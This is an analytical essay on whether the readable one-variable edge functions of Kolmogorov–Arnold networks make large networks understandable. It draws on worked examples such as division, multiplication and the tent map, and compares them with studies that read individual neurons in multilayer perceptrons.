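# Do readable edge functions make a large Kolmogorov–Arnold network understandable?

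## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the claim that they can be read

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is a neural network in which every connection applies its own learned function of one variable and every node adds up its inputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed the current design in *KAN* as an alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard network, in which each connection multiplies its input by a single number. KANs are named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain can be built from continuous functions of one variable and addition.

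Each connection in a trained KAN is a function of one variable, so anyone can plot it on an ordinary graph. Liu and colleagues offered this as a remedy for the opacity of MLPs. A network with three connections gives only three plots, but one that handles images or text gives tens of thousands or more, and its output depends on how all of those curves add up and feed into one another. Being able to read each plot is therefore different from understanding the network, and writers on KANs have not always distinguished the two.

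### Two kinds of layer

Both kinds of network pass numbers through layers of nodes. The table shows how each kind computes the value of node j in one layer from the values x₁, x₂ and so on in the layer before it.

| | MLP | KAN |
|---|---|---|
| On the connection from node i to node j | one number, the weight wᵢⱼ | one learned curve, the edge function φᵢⱼ |
| At node j | add the weighted inputs and a constant bⱼ, then apply a fixed function σ | add the arriving values |
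| Value of node j | σ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ + bⱼ) | Σᵢ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ) |

The designer of an MLP picks σ before training and normally uses the same one at every hidden node. A common choice, ReLU, passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training then adjusts only the weights and the constants. In a KAN, training adjusts the curves, and the nodes have no nonlinearity of their own.

The shape of a network is the list of its layer widths. Shape [2,5,1] means two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output. A KAN layer from m nodes to n nodes has m × n edge functions, so a KAN of shape [2,5,1] has 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15.

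Each edge function has two ingredients:

φ(x) = w_b · SiLU(x) + w_s · spline(x)

SiLU is the fixed smooth curve x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the straight line y = x for large positive ones. The factor w_b scales the SiLU and w_s scales the spline, and training adjusts both. Liu and colleagues start every spline near zero, so an untrained edge is roughly a scaled SiLU. The fixed term makes training easier. In a small test with three-edge networks, those with a SiLU or straight-line term had found the right curves after ten training steps, while those with only a spline had not.

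The spline gives each edge function most of its particular shape. A B-spline is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces joined end to end. It is the sum of a row of overlapping bumps with adjustable heights. The bumps span the range of inputs, which is divided into intervals, and each bump is nonzero over only a few neighbouring intervals (four, for the usual cubic pieces). Training changes the heights, and raising one lifts the curve only over that bump's intervals.

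The grid size is the number of intervals. With a grid size of 5 on the range from −1 to 1, the pieces meet at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the curve has eight bumps. Such an edge has ten adjustable numbers, the eight heights plus w_b and w_s, whereas an MLP connection has one. If the edge starts to receive values between −3 and 3, the training procedure stretches the grid to cover them. A plot of an edge therefore describes it over the range of values it received during training.

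A finer grid allows a more intricate curve, but not always a better one. Liu and colleagues trained a 15-edge network on 1,000 examples, refining its grid in steps from 3 intervals to 1,000. Error on fresh data fell until around 50 intervals, then rose. Past that point, the extra pieces fit quirks of the training sample, and a reader can't distinguish these from real patterns by looking at the plot.

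### Division in three plots

The strongest case for reading KANs is an example from Liu and colleagues, who trained a KAN to divide one positive number by another. They started with shape [2,5,1] and pruned the nodes that contributed little. This left shape [2,1,1], which has two inputs, one hidden node, one output and three edges. They found logarithms and an exponential on those edges, so the network computes x/y as exp(log x − log y).

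The diagram shows three small graphs. The curve on the edge from x climbs steeply near zero and then levels off. The curve on the edge from y is the same shape flipped upside down. The curve on the last edge starts almost flat and rises ever faster. Someone who remembers school mathematics will recognise log x, −log y and the exponential, and the wiring shows that the exponential is applied to the sum of the other two. For x = 6 and y = 2, the first edge returns 1.79 and the second −0.69, the hidden node adds them to get 1.10, and the last edge turns that into 3.

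A trained curve usually matches a textbook function only after some shifting and stretching. The software that Liu and colleagues released takes a candidate function f, which the user names or the program suggests, and fits four numbers a, b, c and d so that c · f(ax + b) + d is as close as possible to the curve. It also draws edges with smaller typical outputs more faintly, so the edges that matter are easier to see.

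Even here, no single plot shows that the effect of x on the quotient depends on y. Raising x by one adds 0.5 to the result when y is 2 but only 0.1 when y is 10. This kind of dependence between inputs is called an interaction. It arises because the exponential acts on the sum of the two logarithms. A reader has to combine the curves to see it, which takes only a moment when there are three.

Recognition also depends on what the reader already knows. Liu and colleagues trained KANs on the relativistic rule for adding two velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv). Working by hand, they had expected to need five layers, but the pruned networks needed only two. They attribute this to a trick physicists know as rapidity, which transforms each velocity by a certain curve, adds the results and transforms back. A physicist might spot this in the plots, but a reader who has never met rapidity would see only unexplained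 curves. Liu and colleagues concede that small networks can make interpretation "subtle", since "information is being squashed into a smaller space than what we are comfortable with".

### What the original paper claimed

The paper appeared as a preprint in April 2024 and in revised form at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The two versions word the claim differently.

In the preprint's abstract, Liu and colleagues write that KANs "outperform MLPs in terms of accuracy and interpretability, on small-scale AI + Science tasks". They repeat the restriction to small scientific problems in their closing advice, where they recommend KANs to people who care about interpretability or accuracy "at least for small-scale AI + Science problems". But in the discussion of related work, they place KANs among architectures whose "model and training method are by design interpretable", without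 mentioning size.

*KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims in its conference abstract that KANs learn "interpretable 1D functions" on their edges and that their "connection graph is also simple enough to be explained". Only part of this general description holds for every KAN. A trained KAN of any size has one-variable functions on its edges, because the architecture allows nothing else. Whether its graph is simple enough to explain depends on how many nodes and edges remain after training and pruning.

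A curve that is easy to plot may still be impossible to interpret. Liu and colleagues fitted two KANs to the same function of four inputs, an exponential of two sines of sums of squares. The network of shape [4,2,1,1] has 11 edges and matches the nesting of the formula, and its curves were smooth. The network of shape [4,9,1] has 45 edges but one layer fewer than the formula calls for. Some of its curves oscillated rapidly, and it began to overfit at large grid sizes. Although every edge in both networks is a function of one variable, being able to read them depended on the network having enough layers for the problem, and the person training it does not usually know in advance how many are enough.

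*KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* names as its major limitation that its examples come from science and "are relatively small-scale", and it leaves large machine-learning tasks to future work. The networks it interprets are tiny. The one for its main mathematical example, in knot theory, has 31 edges. An appendix to the conference version describes larger KANs trained to recognise handwritten digits. The best of them, with shape [784,100,10], has 79,400 edge functions and classifies 98.2% of test images correctly, against 97.9% for an MLP of the same shape. The appendix reports this network's error, accuracy and training time but does not interpret its edge functions.

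Later texts repeat the claim, keeping its qualifications to varying degrees. *Singularity Formation* (2026) repeats the "by design interpretable" sentence almost word for word, again without a limit on size. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe KANs as having an "explicitly compositional and thus more interpretable structure", on the grounds that researchers can view each nonlinearity directly on its edge. They omit the condition about the connection graph, but add that nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models.

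That reservation is about whether people can train a large KAN that works, not whether anyone could read it afterwards. Most of the caution in the original paper is likewise about slow training. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) is unusual because it treats readable edges as an "interpretability premise" that may or may not remain useful when KANs are used inside a language model, and sets out to test it there.

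### Three things "understanding" can mean

"Interpretable" can refer to several properties, two of which the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton separated in his essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He called a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intelligible description, and simulatable if a person can work through the whole model from input to output in a reasonable time. As a model grows, it can remain decomposable after it stops being simulatable. Lipton pointed out that a linear model with a great many coefficients, or a very deep decision tree, can be too large for anyone to work through, although people usually consider these kinds of models transparent.

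One can also ask whether a person can predict what happens when the input or the network itself changes. Barez and colleagues propose measuring a version of this directly. Experimenters would show people an explanation, ask them to predict the model's behaviour on inputs they have not seen, and subtract from their score the score of people who had no explanation. Barez and colleagues also suggest a test in which people use the explanation to propose repairs to a faulty model, and the experimenter counts how many work.

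The division network meets every criterion. Its parts are two logarithms and an exponential. A reader can work out its output with three readings from a graph and one addition. The reader can also predict that doubling y will halve the output, and that flipping the curve on the edge from y upside down will make the network multiply instead of divide.

The digit network has 79,400 edges. Even if every curve were as clean as a logarithm, a person reading one value per second from the plots would need about 22 hours to follow a single image through to its label, not counting the additions. That is too slow to count as simulation in Lipton's sense. Prediction might still be possible if the curves fell into patterns that a person could summarise, but the plots do not provide that summary.

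Depth makes even decomposability doubtful. When an edge leaves an input, the horizontal axis of its plot is that input, such as the brightness of a pixel. When it leaves a hidden node, the axis is the node's value, and the reader has to know what that value stands for. In the division network, it is the logarithm of x/y. Ideally, each hidden node in a larger network would track a single feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a vertical stroke in an image. But many neurons in MLPs are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. If the nodes of a KAN behave the same way, even a smooth curve on an outgoing edge may have a horizontal axis that nobody can label.

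Defenders of KANs correctly argue that the plots leave nothing out, because the output follows by arithmetic from the curves and the wiring. The same is true of a printout of all the weights in an MLP, which people do not regard as an explanation, so a KAN's advantage has to lie in recognition rather than completeness. A weight of 0.37 means little by itself, but someone who recognises a curve as a logarithm can use everything they know about logarithms, for instance that they turn ratios into differences. In the division network, that knowledge is enough to understand the whole from its parts. The dispute about large KANs is over whether it is still enough when a curve's input is the sum of hundreds of other curves and its output is one term among hundreds in the next sum.

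## How simple edge functions combine into complicated ones

A KAN with a single layer has no hidden nodes. Every edge runs straight from an input to the output, so the network adds up its edge functions and does nothing else:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ)

Here the plots describe the model completely. If φ₁ rises by 3 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1, that change adds 3 to the output, whatever the other inputs are. A reader can tell which inputs matter most by how far their curves rise and fall, and can repair a fault by redrawing a single curve. Only the overall height of each curve should be ignored, because, as *Singularity Formation* points out, moving a constant from one curve to another doesn't change the sum. Statisticians call models of this form additive and have used them for decades.

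The smallest Kolmogorov–Arnold network has one edge. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* (Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle, 2025) used such a network to predict whether a Kronecker coefficient, a whole number from the algebra of symmetry, is zero. Each coefficient belongs to three partitions, which are ways of splitting a number into a sum of smaller ones, and the network's only input was a score computed from all three. The learned curve falls steadily over a wide range of scores and crosses zero once, near the average score. The whole network therefore amounts to predicting "not zero" when the score is below average, which is right a little over 80% of the time.

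Additive models are easy to read because they can't contain interactions, but this also limits what they can compute. For any additive f, f(1, 1) + f(−1, −1) equals f(1, −1) + f(−1, 1), since both sides add the same four curve values. For the product xy, the left side is 2 and the right side is −2. An additive model of xy must therefore be wrong by at least 1 at one of these four points, so its worst error there is no better than that of a model that always outputs zero.

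Liu and colleagues ran into this limit when they looked for a formula to calculate a knot's signature, a whole number that helps tell knots apart, from three geometric measurements. They trained KANs of several shapes, replaced each learned curve with the closest textbook function and tested the resulting formulas. The formula from an additive network with three edges gave the right signature for 62.6% of test knots, while the one from a [3,2,1] network, which has eight edges, was right for 84.0%.

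### What a second layer changes

The smallest network with an interaction has two inputs, one hidden node and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = Φ(z), where z = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂)

The inner curves φ₁ and φ₂ sit on the edges into the hidden node, and the outer curve Φ sits on the edge out of it. To find how strongly x₁ affects the output, take the slope of f as x₁ changes and x₂ stays fixed. By the chain rule, this is

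∂f/∂x₁ = Φ′(z) · φ₁′(x₁)

where a prime marks the slope of a curve. The second factor comes from the plot of φ₁ alone. The first is the slope of the outer curve at z, and z depends on x₂. Differentiating again, this time with respect to x₂, gives the rate at which x₂ alters the effect of x₁:

∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ = Φ″(z) · φ₁′(x₁) · φ₂′(x₂)

The second derivative Φ″ measures how sharply Φ bends. If Φ is a straight line, Φ″ is zero everywhere and the network is additive again. Wherever Φ bends, the two inputs interact, unless one of the inner curves is flat at that point.

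In the division network, the exponential is the outer curve. Its bend (second derivative) at z is x/y, and the slopes of the two logarithmic inner curves are 1/x and −1/y. The product of all three is −1/y², so as y grows, the effect of x on the quotient shrinks fastest when y is small. Each plot gives one factor, but the reader must work out z from the two inner plots before reading the bend from the third.

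A single hidden node is still manageable, even with many inputs, because it combines them into one score. If the outer curve only rises, a higher score always means a higher output, and the inner curves can be read much as in an additive model. Butbaia and colleagues found a network close to this when they gave a KAN the raw partitions instead of the ready-made score. For partitions of 12, the network had 36 inputs and, after pruning, one hidden node. It transforms each input by its own curve, adds the results and transforms the sum. It was right 83% of the time. A version with a second hidden layer reached 89%, but it used several nodes in its first hidden layer. Butbaia and colleagues report roughly how many of its nodes are in use and which inputs count most, but they don't give a similar one-sentence description of its calculation.

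With several hidden nodes, each contributes its own term to the interaction:

∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ = Σ_q Φ_q″(z_q) · φ_q1′(x₁) · φ_q2′(x₂)

Here q runs over the hidden nodes, and φ_q1 and φ_q2 are the curves from the two inputs into node q. The terms can reinforce one another or cancel. In the digit network of shape [784,100,10], the interaction of two pixels in the score for one digit is a sum of 100 such terms. To calculate each term, a reader must take two slopes from first-layer plots and one bend from a second-layer plot, and where to read the bend depends on all 784 pixels. There are 306,936 pairs of pixels, and the interaction of each pair can change from image to image.

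### Multiplication from lines and parabolas

Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to multiply two numbers, which may be negative, so the logarithms that worked for division are not available. The pruned network has shape [2,2,1] and six edges, all of them straight lines or parabolas. It uses the identity

xy = (x + y)²/2 − (x² + y²)/2

One hidden node, A, receives x and y through straight lines, so it equals x + y. The other, B, receives them through parabolas and equals x² + y². The edge from A to the output is a parabola that returns A²/2, and the edge from B is a straight line that returns −B/2. The table shows the values as x goes from 1 to 2, first with y = 3 and then with y = −3.

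| | x = 1, y = 3 | x = 2, y = 3 | x = 1, y = −3 | x = 2, y = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node A (x + y) | 4 | 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Node B (x² + y²) | 10 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Edge from A (A²/2) | 8 | 12.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Edge from B (−B/2) | −5 | −6.5 | −5 | −6.5 |
| Output | 3 | 6 | −3 | −6 |

The same step in x raises the output by 3 in the first case and lowers it by 3 in the second. In both cases, the line from x adds 1 to node A, and the parabola from x adds 3 to node B, whose edge to the output then subtracts 1.5. The difference comes from the parabola that leaves A. When y = 3, A moves from 4 to 5, up the right arm of the parabola, and the edge adds 4.5 to the output. When y = −3, A moves from −2 to −1, down the left arm, and the edge subtracts 1.5.

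The formula for the mixed derivative also places the interaction at node A, which contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Node B contributes nothing because the curve leaving it is straight.

The edge from x to B is also misleading on its own. Its parabola suggests that the output depends on the square of x, and that 2 and −2 would have the same effect. But squaring x + y also produces an x² term, and the two cancel, so the output contains no x² term.

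### Nodes that multiply

Liu and a partly new group of co-authors returned to this example in *KAN 2.0* (2024). They concede that the two addition nodes make it "unclear what the network is doing", and that they recognised the identity only "after some consideration". (The one they give is ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, a different way to build the same product.)

Their remedy is to add nodes that multiply. A layer computes its sums as before, then passes some of them on unchanged and multiplies others together, in pairs by default. Multiplication has no trainable parameters, so training still adjusts only the curves. When the researchers trained such a network on xy, it used one multiplication node, and every curve became a straight line. The diagram then shows directly that the effect of x is proportional to y.

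Multiplication nodes help with products but not with other interactions. Liu and colleagues also trained a KAN on the distance between two points, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). If the vertical gap between the points is 0, widening the horizontal gap from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the distance. If the vertical gap is 100, the same change adds only 0.005. This interaction comes from the curvature of the square root, and a multiplication node would not show it. Thresholds can also create interactions without multiplication. If an alarm sounds when heat plus smoke passes some limit, a little more smoke may set it off in a hot room but not in a cold one, even though nothing multiplies heat by smoke.

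Products can also be hard to read when they are large. The two factors that enter a multiplication node are sums of curves. If each is a sum over 64 inputs, multiplying them out gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 products, and the reader has to work out which ones matter. The new design also doesn't require training to use the multiplication nodes, because the network keeps its addition nodes and can still build a product from parabolas.

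### Ten identical plots

Each further layer feeds the results of one set of curves into another, and this can produce behaviour far more intricate than any curve involved. A standard example in mathematics is the tent map, which takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns another:

T(x) = 2x if x ≤ ½, and T(x) = 2 − 2x if x > ½

Its graph is a single peak made of two straight lines. An edge function with straight spline pieces and a grid size of 2 can reproduce it exactly.

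Suppose that a KAN has one node per layer, and that the curve on each edge rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to ½, then falls in a straight line back to 0 as its input goes from ½ to 1. The second edge's input then covers the full range from 0 to 1 twice, so the combined graph has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further edge doubles the number of pieces, so k edges give 2ᵏ pieces, and ten edges give 1,024 pieces and 512 peaks. By contrast, the sum of ten two-piece curves of the same input has at most eleven pieces.

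All ten plots are the same and each is easy to read, but predicting the output from them is hard. An input of 0.3 gives 0.8 after ten steps, while an input of 0.301 gives 0.224. Each edge doubles any error in its input, so an error of 0.001 in reading the first plot grows 512-fold over the remaining nine. Someone who reads the plots to two decimal places learns almost nothing about the output.

The tent map was chosen as a bad case, and training does not usually produce anything like it. It proves only that simple edges do not usefully limit how complicated a deep network can be. It also has a short description, "fold the interval in half ten times", which is easy to find because all the steps are alike.

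The knot formulas show a milder version of the same difficulty in networks that Liu and colleagues actually trained. The formula from the eight-edge network nests sines, tangents and exponentials inside further exponentials, with more than twenty fitted constants. Human mathematicians had earlier found a short expression for the same purpose. If λ is one of the three measurements and μᵣ and μᵢ are the other two, it is

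λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²)

The outputs of the two formulas agree almost perfectly (R² = 0.997, where 1 is perfect). So the network had learned nearly the same function as the short expression. Each of its eight curves had a textbook name, but nobody could have recognised the expression by reading them in order. Liu and colleagues suspected that division was the obstacle. They got closer to the human formula by adding an outside assumption that the answer is a ratio of two polynomials.

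### Counting edges and paths

Liu and colleagues write the output of a general KAN as one nested formula, call it "quite cumbersome" and recommend treating each layer as a unit instead. This simplifies the notation, but a reader of the plots still has to combine the same functions.

A network of shape [64,64,64,1], which is small by machine learning standards, has 64 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 = 8,256 edges. A path through it starts at one input, passes through one node in each hidden layer and ends at the output. There are 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 paths, 4,096 from each input. Adding another hidden layer of 64 nodes raises the number of edges by about half, to 12,352, and multiplies the number of paths by 64, to almost 17 million.

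By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in one input is the sum of the contributions from that input's 4,096 paths, where each contribution is the product of the three slopes along the path. The slopes depend on the current values of the nodes, which depend on the other inputs too. A path that contributes strongly for one input vector can therefore contribute weakly, or with the opposite sign, for another.

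The software that trains neural networks can compute the total effect of each input in one backward pass, without listing paths. But the resulting numbers apply only to one particular input vector, and the same software gives the same kind of numbers for an MLP. To learn more by looking at the curves, a person would have to follow thousands of products of slopes for each input, and the values change with each input vector.

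Large numbers alone don't rule out understanding, though. One of the test functions of Liu and colleagues takes 100 inputs:

f(x₁, …, x₁₀₀) = exp((1/100) · Σᵢ sin²(πxᵢ/2))

A KAN of shape [100,1,1] can represent the exponential of the average of 100 squared sines, one per input, with 101 edges. All 4,950 pairs of inputs interact, because the exponential is curved everywhere. Anyone who knows the formula can still explain the network in a sentence, because its first hundred edge functions are all the same. If they all differed, the explanation would have to be longer.

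### Axes without names

Past the first layer, the horizontal axis of a plot is the value of a hidden node rather than a named input. That value is a sum of curves, and different inputs can produce the same sum. In the multiplication network, node B has the value 10 when x is 1 and y is 3, when x is −3 and y is 1, and at every other point on the same circle around the origin. A reader can describe the node as the squared distance from the origin because all of these points have something recognisable in common.

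In the network of shape [64,64,64,1], each node in the first hidden layer adds up 64 curves. Vast numbers of inputs give such a node the value 1.5, and they need not share any property that people have a word for. Each node in the next layer adds up curves of these sums. A plot from the last layer may then show a clean logarithm, and a reader will know exactly how the output depends on the node's value without knowing what that value represents.

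A name can do a lot. An example in *KAN 2.0* uses Einstein's formula for the mass of a moving body,

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

A KAN needs two layers and five edges to compute relativistic mass from the rest mass m₀, the speed v and the speed of light c. Physicists have long used two intermediate quantities, β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²). When the researchers supplied these as extra inputs, a network with one layer and two edges was enough, because the relativistic mass is m₀ times γ. Trained from a different random start, the network also used β and was less accurate. The network became easier to read because the researchers knew in advance which intermediate quantity to supply.

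### Programs and formulas are deep too

Defenders of KANs can reply that people routinely understand compositions, such as long programs whose functions call other functions, or textbook physics formulas with brackets inside brackets. Liu and colleagues similarly call functions the language of science and say that looking at a KAN is like communicating in that language. On this view, depth helps by breaking a hard calculation into easy steps.

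To compute the distance between two points, Liu and colleagues started with a KAN of shape [4,3,3,1], which the software pruned to [4,2,1,1]. The pruned network matches the calculation a person would write down. The first two hidden nodes hold the horizontal and vertical gaps, the next holds the squared distance, and the last edge takes the square root. Here, the three layers are easier to follow than a single expanded formula.

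A programmer who meets a variable called "distance" can forget how earlier lines computed it. This is safe because the name is correct for every input, and useful because it is much shorter than the code it replaces. An explanation of a KAN needs similar names for its nodes. Later layers receive only each node's value, so a correct name for that value would let the reader forget the curves behind it. But nothing in the architecture ensures that a short, correct name exists. Training optimizes for accurate outputs and, if the user chooses, for few and small active edges. A node can contribute to both while holding a quantity that has no description shorter than the list of curves that feed it.

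Building the network from a known formula avoids the problem. *KAN 2.0* describes a compiler that breaks a formula into a tree of operations and turns the tree into a KAN. It worked on all 120 physics equations the researchers tried. Every node in such a network has a name because it stands for part of an expression that somebody already understood. Users can also reserve parts of a network for chosen groups of inputs. For example, if an output depends on x₁ and x₂ only through the distance of the point (x₁, x₂) from the origin, a user can make the two inputs combine in a separate block before they mix with anything else. This also requires someone to know or guess the structure. Researchers who train a KAN because they don't know the structure have to find the names afterwards.

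Wolff, Eilers and Jiang (2025), who extend KANs to complex numbers in *CVKAN*, praise the readability of individual edges but say that the deeper a network is, the harder it becomes to understand the whole from its parts. They advise weighing model size against performance. This is their judgement, which they did not test on readers.

Removing layers alone does not reliably solve the problem, since the shallow [4,9,1] network in the original paper ended up with rapidly oscillating curves. Wolff and colleagues make the network shallower by using complex-valued edge functions, each of which can do more. An ordinary KAN needs shape [2,3,2], with twelve edges, to square a complex number x + iy, because it has to assemble the product 2xy from squares. Their network needs only one edge. However, the plot of that edge is a surface over a plane instead of a curve, with height showing the size of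 the output and colour showing its angle.

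## The comparison with readable neurons in multilayer perceptrons

Researchers tried to read MLPs part by part long before the current KAN design existed, and their experience supports two arguments against relying on readable edges. First, the connections of an MLP are already readable, yet nobody claims to understand a large MLP for that reason. Second, researchers found readable meanings for some individual neurons (hidden nodes together with their nonlinearities), but the networks stayed largely unexplained. The first argument nearly proves its conclusion, though that conclusion is modest. The second rests on experience, and results from 2026 have weakened it.

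### Weights are readable too

An MLP weight, plotted as a function, is a straight line through the origin, which is at least as easy to read as any curve in a KAN. The ReLU at each node is nearly as simple, with a single bend at zero.

Anyone can redraw a ReLU network as a KAN. Let zᵢ be the sum that arrives at hidden node i, before the ReLU acts on it. The sums in the next layer are

zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · ReLU(zᵢ) + bⱼ

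Each term in the sum depends on a single number, zᵢ, so it is an edge function, φᵢⱼ(z) = wᵢⱼ · ReLU(z). The constant bⱼ can go into any one of the edge functions entering node j. In the first layer, where no ReLU comes before the weights, the edge functions are straight lines.

Redrawn this way, the digit-recognising MLP of shape [784,100,10] becomes a KAN with 78,400 straight lines and 1,000 lines with one bend. It gives the same outputs, and every one of its plots is simpler than a logarithm. If readable edge functions were enough for understanding, redrawing the network this way would explain a ReLU network of any size, which nobody thinks it does. Liu and colleagues motivate KANs by saying that it is "challenging to interpret what MLPs are doing under the hood".

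So readable parts can't be enough to make a network understandable. KAN plots can still be useful, but anyone defending them has to point to something besides readability, such as how much a reader learns from each curve or how few curves there are.

### A KAN rewritten as an MLP

The translation also works in the other direction. In a review of the original paper, which he summarised on the forum LessWrong, Vikas Dhiman argued that KANs are MLPs with splines as their activation functions. The reason is that a spline is a weighted sum of fixed bumps. With a grid size of 5, one can pass each node's value through nine fixed curves, namely the eight bumps and the SiLU, and then connect the nine results to the next layer with ordinary weights. As long as all the edges leaving a node share a grid, the outputs don't change. A plot of one edge function is then a picture of nine weights. (The tenth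 adjustable number on the edge, w_s, only rescales the bumps.)

If the spline pieces are straight, even the bumps can come from ReLUs. For example, the expression

[ReLU(x + 0.2) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.6)] / 0.4

is zero up to −0.2, rises to 1 at 0.2, falls back to zero at 0.6 and stays there. Cubic pieces need cubes of ReLUs instead. Southworth, Cyr and colleagues (2025) studied this relationship between KANs and MLPs formally and used it to train MLPs faster.

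If the same calculation can take the form of a KAN or an MLP, as Dhiman says, then a KAN's readability comes from how it groups its numbers, though Dhiman draws no conclusion about interpretability in his summary. The grouping helps a reader recognise a curve, but it covers only numbers that share a starting node and an end node, so it doesn't show how different edges work together.

### Would fewer edges be enough?

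Defenders of KANs can answer that an edge function can represent more than a weight can, so a network may need far fewer of them. The logarithm in the division network is an example. A curve made of straight pieces needs 19 pieces to stay within 0.001 of log x between 1 and 10. An MLP with one hidden layer of ReLUs therefore needs about 19 hidden nodes and 38 weights to match what a KAN with a fine enough grid represents with one edge. Someone could still plot the combined output of those 19 nodes and recognise the logarithm, but only after working out that the nodes belong together. In a larger MLP, where each hidden node mixes many inputs, there may be no such separable group.

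Liu and colleagues report that, in solving a partial differential equation, a two-layer KAN ten nodes wide had an error 100 times smaller than a four-layer MLP 100 nodes wide, with about 100 parameters instead of about 10,000. Their digit experiment gives no evidence that a KAN can use similarly fewer parameters on that task, because they compared it with an MLP of the same shape.

This reply makes the answer depend on the network's size rather than its kind. Where a KAN with 30 edges can replace an MLP with thousands of weights, it is much easier to understand. The same ratio helps much less at the scale of modern language models. Even if KANs always needed only a hundredth as many connections, one that replaced an MLP with a billion weights would still have ten million edge functions.

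### Do selective neurons matter more?

The argument from neurons is older. Barez and colleagues recount in their survey that researchers who inspected language networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation. It was natural to hope that such neurons were the important ones and that cataloguing more of them would make a network understandable.

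Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the first half of that hope on image classifiers. They scored each unit by how strongly it preferred one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average on the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on sevens and 0.1 on the remaining digits scores 0.8. The researchers then fixed each unit's output at zero and recorded how much the network's error on test images grew. If readable units contributed more to the network's accuracy, removing the selective ones should have increased the error more.

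A unit's selectivity generally did not predict how much damage removing it caused. In an MLP trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a network for small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though mostly in the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on the large ImageNet collection, selective units again mattered no more than the others. Many units that clearly responded most strongly to one class could be switched off with almost no damage.

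Morcos and colleagues pointed out that they had measured preference for whole classes, such as "seven" or "dog", and not for smaller features, such as a curved stroke or an ear. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) complicated the result further by finding that removing a unit often damages accuracy on a few particular classes, and more so than removing a random mixture of units. Measuring only overall accuracy hides this damage. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), reviewing the conflicting follow-ups, notes that redundancy is another problem. If two units carry the same information, removing either one alone has no effect, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

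These studies show that a person can't tell how much a unit matters from how easy it is to read, though they don't show that readable units are unimportant. A follow-up paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), warned that the appeal of single neurons "can encourage an overreliance on intuition".

### Meanings that change with the examples

A neuron's apparent meaning may also be an accident of the examples used to find it. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run a large body of text through the network, pick out the passages that activate the neuron most and look for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to Google's language model BERT with four different collections of text.

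The main example is neuron 221. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described events and opened with a date, while those from novels had characters taking objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

The researchers then showed two people sets of ten sentences, some of them the top sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and others drawn at random, without saying which were which. Both people found a pattern for 20 of the 25 neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but they changed from one collection to another, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, looked just as meaningful,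 with patterns in 27 of 33 cases.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic. That topic depends on what the collection contains. Some directions did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. In any single collection, this was true of between 23% and 30% of the pairs.

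Some neurons may be safer to label than others. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting one particular next word are more likely to behave consistently, although it grants that the illusion could still arise. Also, the "neurons" in the BERT study were the 768 entries of the vector that BERT's final layer outputs, not hidden nodes of an MLP, and later work suggests that this makes a considerable difference.

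### Labelling every neuron

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, based on text that activated it. GPT-4 then predicted from the explanation alone how active the neuron would be at each word of other text. They scored each explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations, with 1 as the best possible score.

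GPT-2 XL has 307,200 such neurons. According to OpenAI, just over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, received an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and the "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and the method worked less well on larger models. Some of the low scores may reflect GPT-4's limits, since people wrote better explanations than it did. But OpenAI suggested that many neurons may have no short explanation, because they respond to several unrelated things or to something people have no word for.

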